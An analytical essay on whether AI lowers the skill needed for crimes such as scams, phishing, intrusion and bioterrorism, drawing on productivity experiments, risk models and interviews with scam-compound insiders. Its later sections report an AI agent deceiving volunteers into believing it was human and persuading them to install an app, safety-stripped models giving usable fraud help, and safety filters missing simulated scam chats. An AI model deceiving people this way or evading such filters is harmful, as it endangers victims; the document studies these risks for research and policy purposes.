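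Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, treat the ability to notice and deal with AI's mistakes as a separate trait, which they call AI literacy. They show that a more capable AI can make its users less productive if it fails as often as before, because people put in less effort when they expect good help and then do worse when it fails. They also summarise *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), which finds that differences in how much people benefit from AI first shrink as it improves, because it makes up for a lack of basic skill, and later grow again because good judgement becomes more important.

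Experts do not always catch mistakes either. Caosun and Aral cite decades of research in aviation and medicine in which people followed incorrect automated advice, and neither experience nor training reliably prevented it. Comparing a user who spots every mistake with one who spots none therefore exaggerates the difference between real experts and novices.

### Work in which AI closed the gap

Experiments on lawful work can show which kinds of tasks have a low $\beta$. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, AI helped less experienced workers most. Aouad and colleagues note that the studies with this pattern mostly involve tasks AI does well, so people can simply follow its suggestions.

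*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) summarises Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment, which shows how this can happen. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations and let roughly half of them, chosen at random, use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT reduced the average time from 27 minutes to 17 and raised the average grade from 3.8 to 4.5 out of 7. People who scored one point higher on the first task scored about 0.41 points higher on the second without ChatGPT, but only 0.14 points higher with it.

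The participants added very little to ChatGPT's work. A third of those with access said they submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited usually spent only a few minutes doing so. Their edits did not improve their grades, and on average they scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. AI made participants more equal mainly because their own skill stopped mattering. The tasks also suited this approach because they called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, without specialised knowledge of the context or precise facts.

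Autor also reports an experiment by Cruces and colleagues in which 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the gap was 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. The more educated participants gave the AI more specific instructions and were less likely to copy its output in full (60% did, compared with 70% of the less educated), but copying was evidently good enough to close most of the gap.

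These results are worrying for any harmful activity whose hardest step resembles these tasks, because a novice could submit the AI's first draft and do about as well as someone more skilled. But all of Noy and Zhang's participants were professionals working on tasks from their own fields, so the experiment doesn't show how much AI helps a complete outsider.

### Work in which skill still mattered

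Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, did test outsiders. They asked employees of IG Group, a British financial technology company, to plan and then write an article for the company's website, and randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 12 participants were web analysts who wrote such articles as part of their job, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technology specialists.

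Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without AI, the web analysts' plans averaged 3.82, compared with 3.04 for the marketing specialists and 3.02 for the technology specialists. With AI, the three groups averaged 4.12, 4.18 and 4.05, respectively. Both the marketing and technology specialists scored higher with AI than the web analysts did without it.

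For the articles themselves, AI raised the marketing specialists' score to 3.92, almost level with the web analysts' 3.96, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 with or without it. This difference between the two groups of outsiders fits the idea that people gain most from AI when they already have most of the relevant knowledge.

Candelon and Bojinov (2026; Bojinov was one of the researchers) report in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that the technology specialists made the AI's good drafts worse because they did not know what a good article looked like. They preferred short, direct documents, so they shortened the articles too much, cut what they saw as marketing spin, and removed the lines that asked readers to take action. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The plans were easier to get right because they followed a template and even a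 novice could judge the AI's suggestions.

Leaving the drafts alone might not have helped the technology specialists. According to Harvard Business Review, many of them copied and pasted the AI's suggestions, but the group still scored no better than without AI. The experiment was also small, since the 12 web analysts were split into a group with AI and a group without. The researchers designed the study in 2024, so the tools are now old.

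According to Rand, AI cut average writing time across the groups from 87 minutes to 22, and planning time from 63 to 23. The technology specialists' articles, which scored 3.4, were mediocre rather than useless. That might be good enough for a harmful activity that can succeed with mediocre work, but these outsiders would still be unable to carry out one that demands expert quality.

Running a business is a more open-ended task than writing an article. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, giving a random group an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser,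 while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference apparently came from which suggestions they followed. This is stronger evidence that checking matters than the IG interviews, because the researchers measured business results over months and could largely rule out that weaker entrepreneurs asked worse questions. It also shows that AI's help can leave people with little skill worse off, which an uplift study would miss if it only counted how much useful advice the AI gave.

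Aouad and colleagues describe two more cases. In a university debating competition, stronger students gained more from AI because they made better use of the information it gave them. In a trial with management consultants, people who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities were less likely to reach a correct answer than people without it.

Across these studies, AI helped weaker workers most when it could produce a usable result by itself or when a beginner could easily judge what it produced. It helped skilled people more when users had to choose among plausible suggestions, adapt them to particular circumstances, or recognise that the AI was wrong. How hard the task is for a human matters less than one might expect. A persuasive letter can be hard to write, but the writer may be able to use an AI's first draft. Someone with a struggling shop may understand five sensible ideas for improving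 it and still be unable to choose the best one.

### What ordinary use of AI adds

Experiments test a few tasks chosen by researchers. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a much wider range. It analyses a million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website and a million records of use, mostly by businesses, through the company's programming interface. The data come from November 2025, when most people in the sample were using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

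People used Claude somewhat more for the skilled parts of their work. The tasks it covered required an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for tasks across the economy. That difference of about a year is a much weaker pattern than the one described in heise's *AI Use*, a news report on the study, which says people primarily delegate complex tasks and keep the routine ones. Anthropic estimates that removing the tasks Claude covers would lower the average skill level of jobs, but raise it in a few occupations, such as real estate management.

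Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college degree and 70% of those that required less than a high school education. This small difference suggests that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how well AI will do it. But neither rate is high enough to complete a long chain of tasks reliably. At a 66% success rate, five independent tasks would all succeed only 13% of the time if nobody corrected the mistakes. The true rates may be lower, because Claude judged its own success and probably missed some of its mistakes.

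Users can correct many mistakes as they go. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In Anthropic's data, the success rate fell to half at about 3.5 hours through the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic suggests this is partly because users break long tasks into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way, as in Kremer's model with checks between stages. But users also tend to choose tasks they expect Claude to manage, so the gap between 2 and 19 hours overstates the benefit of human guidance.

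Experience with AI itself seems to help too. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) used data from February 2026 and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. Longer-term users more often refined their work with Claude over several rounds instead of handing over the whole task. They may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have quit before reaching six months.

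An advantage of 3 to 5 points is small compared with the gap between an expert and a novice in most fields. Six months of learning to use a chatbot would not make someone a virologist. But the advantage could still matter in a task with many steps. Raising the success rate of each step from 66% to 70% increases the chance of completing five steps from 13% to 17%.

### When the agent checks its own work

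In the experiments above, people had to judge whether the AI's answers were good. An agent can do some of this checking itself. It can run a program it has written, read the error message, and try again without involving the user. In Caosun and Aral's terms, this moves part of the gain from $\beta$, which depends on the user's skill, to $\alpha$, which everyone gets.

Self-checking can help even when it is imperfect. Without checks, the AI that does each of five steps correctly 80% of the time completes the activity 33% of the time. If it notices half of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once, it completes the activity 53% of the time. An unskilled user gets all of this improvement, while an expert who would have caught the same mistakes only saves some time.

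Agents also change how people divide up work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models jobs in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as one chain. In the model, it can be cheapest to let AI do a step that a person would do better, if the step belongs to such a chain. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it already does the steps next to it. A harmful activity should therefore be easier to hand over to an agent if the steps that AI does well are consecutive than if steps that need a person are scattered among them.

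Long chains of steps give people fewer chances to notice a mistake before it affects later steps. Unlike experts, novices who could not have spotted the mistake lose nothing by this, which is one reason to expect agents to help novices more than chatbots do.

Ide and Talamàs, whose model Autor summarises, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, AI that only gives advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while AI that works independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can supervise many agents at once. The least knowledgeable lose out because they have to compete with agents for work. That loss doesn't apply to misuse, since a novice offender isn't competing with an agent for a job. The experts' advantage still applies, because someone who can direct 50 agents well may gain far more than a beginner with one. Autor calls the model formally elegant but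 "profoundly reductive", and doubts its relevance.

Some evidence suggests that expertise still helps people who use agents. Caosun and Aral cite a 2026 study by Sarkar in which experienced programmers working with agents got results closer to what they wanted, and accepted the agents' suggestions more often, than less experienced ones. With simpler tools that only complete lines of code, the less experienced programmers accepted suggestions more often. One possible explanation is that experienced programmers give agents better instructions. If so, knowing what to ask for is another hidden step.

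Self-checking can replace expertise only to the extent that the agent can detect its failures. A program either runs or crashes, so an agent can keep correcting it. There is no such test for whether a business plan is wise, and if the model that wrote the plan also reviews it, the review may repeat the original mistake. When a person has to carry out a step by hand, the agent usually has only that person's report, and a novice may not notice the detail that would reveal the problem.

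## From a lower skill threshold to more misuse: what the models predict

Someone who becomes able to commit a crime may never try it, and someone who tries may fail or do little damage. For terrorism, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate harm by multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of success and by the severity of a successful attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the rate of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI could both draw in more attackers and let each of them work faster. The number of attackers in turn depends on how many people are able to attack and what share of them want to. This gives five factors:

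$$\text{Harm} = N \times w \times a \times p \times d$$

$N$ is the number of people able to carry out the activity, $w$ is the share of them who want to, $a$ is the number of attempts each willing person makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ is the damage per success. Deskilling raises $N$, while a speed-up mainly raises $a$, $p$ and $d$.

Small increases in several factors can produce a large increase in harm because the factors multiply. An AI that raised $N$, $a$, $p$ and $d$ by 50% each would multiply harm by about five.

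Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this kind of model to nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more, and no single factor explained most of the increase. But the researchers call these results illustrative, and human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks (extortion by malicious software) on small and medium-sized firms. For the rest, the researchers used language models in place of experts. Language models also estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

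### How many people a lower threshold lets in

The entry rule determines who can do an activity, but how many people qualify depends on how skill is distributed. Suppose that skill in a population of one million follows a bell curve, so about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens when the threshold falls by one standard deviation from three starting levels.

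| Threshold, in standard deviations above average | People able before | People able after | Increase | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 4 | 0.3 | 32 | 110 times | 31 |
| From 3 to 2 | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17 times | 21,400 |
| From 1 to 0 | 159,000 | 500,000 | 3 times | 341,000 |

The rarer the skill, the larger the proportional increase but the smaller the number of newcomers. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 only triples the number of people who can do the activity, but it adds 16 times as many newcomers as lowering it from 3 to 2. The top row matches Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that AI newly qualifies few people for the most expert occupations. Even a few people per million can matter, though, if each could do enormous damage. In a country of 300 million, the number of capable people in the top row would rise from about 86 to 9,500.

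The table also shows how large a speed-up would match the effect of deskilling. If the threshold stayed at 3, the 1,350 people above it would have to make 17 times as many attempts to match the effect of lowering it to 2. If it stayed at 1, the people above it would have to make only three times as many to match the effect of lowering it to 0. A speed-up is therefore most likely to outweigh new entrants in crimes that many people can already commit.

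These comparisons assume that newcomers are as skilled as the original group, but most newcomers would only just reach the threshold. If the 21,400 newcomers in the middle row succeeded a tenth as often as the original 1,350 people, the number of successes would rise by a factor of 2.6 instead of 17.

A bell curve also describes specialised skills poorly. Most people have no training in virology, so a realistic curve would have a huge spike at zero and a thin tail of people with some training. As AI improved, the number of people able to do the activity would grow slowly at first, then jump once the activity no longer required training.

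### What makes an activity open early

An activity is likely to open to unskilled people early if AI can completely do its hardest steps, which at present mostly means steps done in language or code. An activity that also requires manual skill is likely to open later, because advice from a chatbot does not replace practice.

It also helps if failures have minor consequences and are quick to notice, because a novice who fails most of the time can then keep trying. It helps too if the output is easy to check, either for the user or for an agent that can test its own work.

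Finally, AI lowers the skill threshold only if offenders could not already buy the hardest step.

Apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people have most of these properties. The software does the difficult image editing, and the user can see at once whether the result looks real. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) were concerned about teenagers using these apps. They also expected AI to increase the number of attackers more generally, as specialised software toolkits had done for scams.

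Having most of these properties is not enough, however, if AI cannot do one of the hard steps.

### Predictions for four kinds of misuse

Scams have nearly all the properties. Most of the work is conversation, and an offender who gets no reply can write to someone else. But running a scam already took little skill, so AI should raise $a$ more than $N$, and existing groups should reach more victims with less labour.

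AI could also change whom scammers target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Because targeted attackers reach far fewer people, they must choose victims worth more than average. An AI that did this per-victim work would make ordinary people profitable targets. The prediction for scams would be wrong if most of the growth in scams came from people who could not have run one before, while established groups did no more than they used to.

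Malware and network intrusion also consist mostly of work in code, and agents can test much of what they produce. However, offenders can already buy many of the tools, and the most advanced attacks still require experts. The models therefore predict that AI will speed up experienced attackers and bring in some newcomers, who will mostly carry out simple attacks that bought tools already made possible. Advanced intrusions should open to unskilled people later, perhaps suddenly, when agents can do the hardest steps. This prediction would be weakened if untrained people began carrying out advanced intrusions while AI still offered experienced attackers little.

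That moment may be close. In a July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier argues that most current AI systems can carry out cyberattacks automatically, although they do better when skilled people use them.

Biology should open to beginners much later because it requires physical skill, experiments are slow, and a beginner may not know why one failed. AI should greatly improve beginners' answers to written questions but help them much less to complete laboratory work. People with some laboratory training should gain more from it there than beginners do. A controlled experiment could refute the prediction about beginners by showing that those with AI complete laboratory work far more often than similar people with only the internet.

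Writing may not have been the hardest step in influence operations. AI can produce fluent text in many languages, but an operation also needs an audience that will read and believe it. If reaching people is the bottleneck, AI should lead to many more posts, some of them from new operators, without a matching increase in the number of people they reach or persuade. This prediction would fail if small operators with no following repeatedly used AI-written text to reach large audiences.

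Researchers had published some of the relevant evidence before anyone could test these predictions, so a match is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. The number of offenders is also hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that scams and other crimes using AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

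### Most people who could do harm do not

The main objection to these predictions is that lack of ability seldom stops people from committing crimes. Most adults could already commit some serious crime if they wanted to. If $w$ is tiny, raising $N$ may make little difference.

Many crimes are unprofitable, which is one reason people do not commit crimes they could commit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to go unharmed each year. It argues that an attack on large numbers of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information was worth.

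AI could weaken this protection by making attacks cheaper. Suppose that finding a dog's name costs $5 in labour and that one name in 1,000 brings in $1,000. The attacker takes in an average of $1 per target and loses $4. If AI reduced the cost to 10 cents, the attacker would make a profit of 90 cents per target. More of the people who could already do the attack would then have a reason to, even though nobody's skill had changed. A speed-up can therefore raise $w$ as well as $a$.

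Joining a criminal group can also take money and trust. The human experts in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues discussed the view that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. One group, LockBit, asked new partners to deposit one bitcoin. The experts also questioned whether existing groups would launch many more attacks even if AI saved them time, because more attacks might attract attention. But some thought newcomers could work without an established group, especially in places with weak law enforcement.

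Terrorists have other reasons to hold back. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population rely on it for recruits and resources, and may lose its support if they kill indiscriminately. They also note that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which they attribute to the difficulty of carrying out such attacks. The manuals, which unlike a chatbot cannot answer questions, provide knowledge but leave the other hard steps in place. The entry rule would therefore also predict no surge, so the lack of one is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems.

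### When car theft became easier

Car theft provides better evidence that ability matters. Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit their American cars with immobilisers, which make a car harder to start without its key. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of their 2015 models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. Even so, owners of Hyundais and Kias reported thefts at close to the national rate before 2020.

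Then videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media. Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study of American insurance data, attributes the increase in thefts partly to these videos. Theft claims for the most vulnerable Hyundais and Kias peaked at more than 37 a year per 1,000 insured vehicles, while the national rate for cars of similar age stayed below three. Many of these cars had been easy to steal for years, so the spread of knowledge about how to steal them is a more likely cause of the increase than any change in the cars.

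The thieves may also have been unusually young. Fortune (2023) reported that police in a dozen cities partly attributed a rise in juvenile arrests for car theft to crimes committed for an online audience. But criminologists warned that arrest figures may exaggerate teenagers' role, because police are more likely to catch inexperienced offenders. Records of AI misuse could have the same bias, making novices seem more common than they are.

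Making theft harder had the opposite effect. Hyundai and Kia released an anti-theft software upgrade in 2023, and the Highway Loss Data Institute found that upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without it. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged the cars in failed attempts. If so, the upgrade reduced $p$ more than $a$. Owners who got the upgrade may have been more careful in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for factors such as location and the driver's age.

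van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, provide stronger causal evidence by studying a European Union rule that made immobilisers compulsory in new cars. They estimate that the device reduced car theft by 40%, even after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without one. Many potential thieves evidently gave up when stealing a car became harder.

These findings suggest that deskilling increases crime when many people already have a motive. Plenty of people would like a free car or an exciting video, but very few want to cause mass death, so the same increase in ability could have a much smaller effect on terrorism.

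### Small shares of large groups

Even a rare motive can matter if enough people gain the ability to act on it. Suppose one person in 10,000 at every skill level wants to carry out some attack. In the bell curve example, the chance that the population of one million includes anyone both willing and able is about 13% with a threshold of 3 and about 90% with a threshold of 2.

This calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to want to do harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that they may be less likely to, because someone with the skill to cause mass death probably has a good career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Schneier argues that long professional training also teaches ethics, and that this is why murderous doctors are so rare.

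If the essays are right, a count of the newcomers understates the danger they add. Suppose one in 100,000 of the original 1,350 people wants to carry out the attack, compared with one in 10,000 of the newcomers. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would then multiply the expected number of people who are both willing and able by about 160, although it multiplies the number who are able by only 17. Neither essay gives data on how much motive varies with skill, so the size of this effect is unknown.

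The effect may also be smaller because, although AI can spare someone years of training, the attack itself may still take months of patient work. Amodei says most disturbed individuals may not have that much patience. Whatever kept them from finishing a degree might also keep them from finishing an attack. He calls the gap between what AI makes possible and what people choose to do the best objection to worries about biological misuse.

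Amodei nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change, ideologically motivated terrorists can be very patient, and a rare motive only has to arise once. He expects some delay between biological attacks becoming widely possible and the first one, but sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years. This argument works for attacks that could kill millions but has little force for ordinary fraud, where one more offender makes almost no difference. The motive for fraud, however, is already common.

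### Whether experts reach dangerous ability first

As AI improves, the first people to cross a high threshold will be those just below it. In the bell curve example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.9 allows about 500 more people to do the activity, all of them more skilled than 99.8% of the population. A person of average skill cannot do it until the threshold has fallen to 0, and by then half a million people can. Researchers who wait for an ordinary beginner to succeed before they worry will therefore be warned very late.

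People already above the threshold may benefit even earlier, because they know what to ask and can recognise many of the AI's mistakes. Amodei warns that AI may also let experts cause destruction on a larger scale, which would raise $d$ without adding anyone to $N$.

Past attacks give some reason to worry about experts. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a skilled organisation, and a biodefence researcher seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. But only skilled people can succeed at attacks that require a lot of skill, so we can infer little from successful attacks about how many unskilled people would have done the same if they could.

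Novices are worth watching because there are so many of them. If there are 1,000 novices for every expert and both groups are equally willing to attempt an attack, novices will cause as many successful attacks as experts even if each attempt is only a thousandth as likely to succeed. Experiments could easily miss such a low success rate. If experts succeeded half the time and novices 0.05% of the time, a study of 100 novices would have about a 95% chance of seeing no successes.

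In work where people need skill to use AI's help, such as laboratory biology, novice misuse should appear only after experts have benefited. But experts will not always benefit first, because in activities where the user can simply copy what the AI produces, novices may gain the ability as soon as the AI does.

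## Scams: AI replaces labour that was already unskilled

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online, chats with them every day for weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The victim sees invented profits, pays in more, and cannot get the money back. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Most of the work is typing messages, so language models could plausibly do it.

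For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 syndicate insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

### Who does the work in a scam compound

The researchers reconstructed the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from insiders' accounts and figures that its personnel department confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff contacted victims and won their trust. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed the operation.

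The conversational work required little expertise even before AI. Syndicates gave newcomers playbooks and scripts, and could use people with no similar experience. One trafficking survivor described copying and pasting ready-made dialogue, but had also received a lot of training in manipulation. Once a victim trusted a worker, the worker had to hand the conversation to senior staff. Insiders throughout the study described this last stage as too important to leave to anyone else.

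Automating the conversations would therefore leave the skill threshold unchanged under the entry rule. The syndicate could do the same business with fewer workers, but an outsider would still have to know how to extract and launder the money.

If AI did all the chatting, the Myanmar division could handle its existing victims with 40 people instead of 300. The supply of specialists would limit how many more victims it could handle, because a syndicate cannot train a money launderer with a script. If the 40 were already fully occupied, handling five times as many victims would require about 200 people in the same roles.

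However, the expert steps may be less of a barrier than this suggests. Offenders can buy some of them. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost little more than $200. Syndicates reserve the final stage for their best people, but this does not prove that a beginner would always fail at it. Syndicates may use their best people there because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work, which is also why Rembrandt painted the faces himself in Kremer's example.

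Suppose a specialist gets money from half of the victims who reach the final stage, a beginner gets money from one in ten, and each victim takes 40 hours of chatting. Without AI, a specialist working alone would spend 80 hours for each success and a beginner 400. If AI did the chatting, the beginner could fail nine times out of ten and lose very little. AI could therefore bring in some less skilled offenders without making them any better at getting victims to hand over money. The entry rule leaves out this possibility because it assumes that people below the threshold produce nothing.

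### How syndicates use AI

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described trials of more extensive automation, such as one worker using AI to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody reported that AI had taken over the whole trust-building stage, let alone the entire scam.

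The main obstacle to automation was cost, as insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI models. A syndicate that pays its workers almost nothing can wait much longer than a lawful firm before automating their work. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, because AI prices are falling and police raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of people in one place.

The interviews are good evidence about how syndicates use AI, although the 87% comes from a single division and may not be typical. They provide no evidence about new entrants, such as someone who started scamming alone with a chatbot, because the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and the insiders had worked for established operations.

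### AI against human operators

The researchers also tested whether AI could do the conversational work as well as people. They told volunteers from a university community that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the volunteers believed both were people. Both partners used a platonic version of the scammers' methods, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

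Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed the app that the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the person recommended. Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores (p = 0.007). During the week, even among those who became suspicious, nearly all concluded that they were talking to a person. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, however, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which.

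The evidence on app installs is weaker than the evidence on trust. Of the 22 volunteers, ten installed the AI's app and four installed the person's. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap of that size would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many of the four also installed the AI's app. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the person recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found one more useful.

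The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, but a real target can stop replying at any time. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. But Gressel and colleagues point out that their volunteers probably knew more about technology than typical victims, which should have made them harder to deceive.

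Despite these problems, the experiment makes it plausible that AI could do most of the work of the 87%. It is much weaker evidence that a beginner could run the scam, because security researchers had to build custom software before the AI could pass as a person for a week. A gang doing the same in 2025 would have needed programmers. Automating the conversation therefore replaced an easy task with a harder one, programming, although coding agents have probably made that easier since then.

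### Foreign languages and personal tailoring

Two parts of scamming did require scarce skills: writing fluently in the victim's language and tailoring messages to individual victims.

A script lets almost anyone hold a conversation in a language they know, but few people can write convincing Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. According to the insiders, ChatGPT lets workers write to victims in all three like native speakers. Scamming people abroad now takes less skill, because a worker who speaks only Chinese can chat with someone in Brazil.

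The uplift is smaller than it first appears because translation software already existed. Some workers pasted its output into ChatGPT to make it sound more natural. Large syndicates could also look for workers who spoke the victims' language, which lone fraudsters could not do. Better translation should therefore help small operators the most, and they are the offenders researchers know least about.

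Tailoring matters most in phishing, in which offenders send deceptive messages to get people to open a link or give away information. Most phishing messages are generic because researching each recipient takes time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do both the research and the writing. The study recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups.

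| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Human help added almost nothing, much as editing did not improve ChatGPT's drafts in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. Studies from the previous year had found that AI needed such help to match experts. So by late 2024, a beginner with this tool could probably have done about as well as an expert at getting clicks. But experts had built the tool and written the instructions it followed.

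Each group contained only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The comparison also understates the benefit of tailoring. The AI wrote a different email for each person, while the experts wrote one for the whole group. The single email worked because the recipients were all students or researchers who might be interested in the same project. For a more varied audience, the experts would have had to write many different emails, and the AI's cost advantage would have been much larger.

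Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Established attackers can exploit this at least as well as newcomers can.

Later studies have added only limited evidence. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found that people considered AI-tailored emails more convincing and less suspicious than real phishing emails. But they did not send the emails to anyone, and they compared them with emails by ordinary criminals, not experts. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, cite a 2026 experiment in which AI-generated phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. The recipients were very different from those in the 2024 experiment, so the result does not show that AI had become worse since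 then.

A click is also only one step towards stealing money. An offender who obtains someone's bank password still has to get the money out and launder it, and none of these experiments tested whether AI helps with that.

### Whether AI can explain how to commit fraud

In the experiments above, AI did part of the work itself, but an outsider might also ask it how to carry out a fraud. Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how useful the answers would be. They wrote questions about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, and had experts in law enforcement and policy check that the scenarios were realistic. The imagined user was a person with few technical skills, a person with technical training, or an organised group.

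The researchers collected 20,088 responses from 14 models and used another model to grade them on two six-point scales. The first scale measured whether an offender could use the response directly, and 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% were ready to use or better. The second scale measured whether the response provided more than a web search would, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

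The choice of model made the biggest difference. Two of the models were versions that other developers had altered to remove the safety training, and 22.5% of the responses from these two were ready to use or better. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher. The user's stated level of skill had very little effect.

The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, concludes that current text models provide "limited operational uplift for fraud". But the evaluation did not measure uplift directly, because nobody attempted a task with AI or with a search engine. Experts instead estimated what a search would have found. The low scores also include refusals, so they partly reflect the models' safety training rather than their ability. An average across 14 models is a poor guide to the help available, since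 a criminal can choose the most helpful one. The study also left out cloned voices and fake videos, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

The finding about stated skill suggests that beginners and organised groups would receive similar answers, but not that they could use them equally well. In the Kenyan business experiment, strong and weak entrepreneurs also received similar advice, but only the strong ones seemed to benefit.

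These low scores are consistent with the finding that every recently interviewed insider used AI, because the insiders did not need AI to explain how to run a scam. Their syndicates already had playbooks. They needed help with translation and friendly conversation, which look innocent on their own. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial safety filters, and the filters did not correctly identify any of them. They flagged a few, but for unrelated reasons such as classifying a joke as harassment. Safeguards may therefore do more to stop outsiders from learning a fraud than to stop syndicates from speeding one up, which would make existing offenders' share of the benefit even larger.

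### What counts as AI-linked crime

Official statistics count very different things, so they may not be a better way to find out who benefits. In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. The figure comes from its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey that 36 countries completed. The 55% is the share of respondents who answered "occasionally" (47%) or "frequently" (8%) to a question about AI in cybercrime cases.

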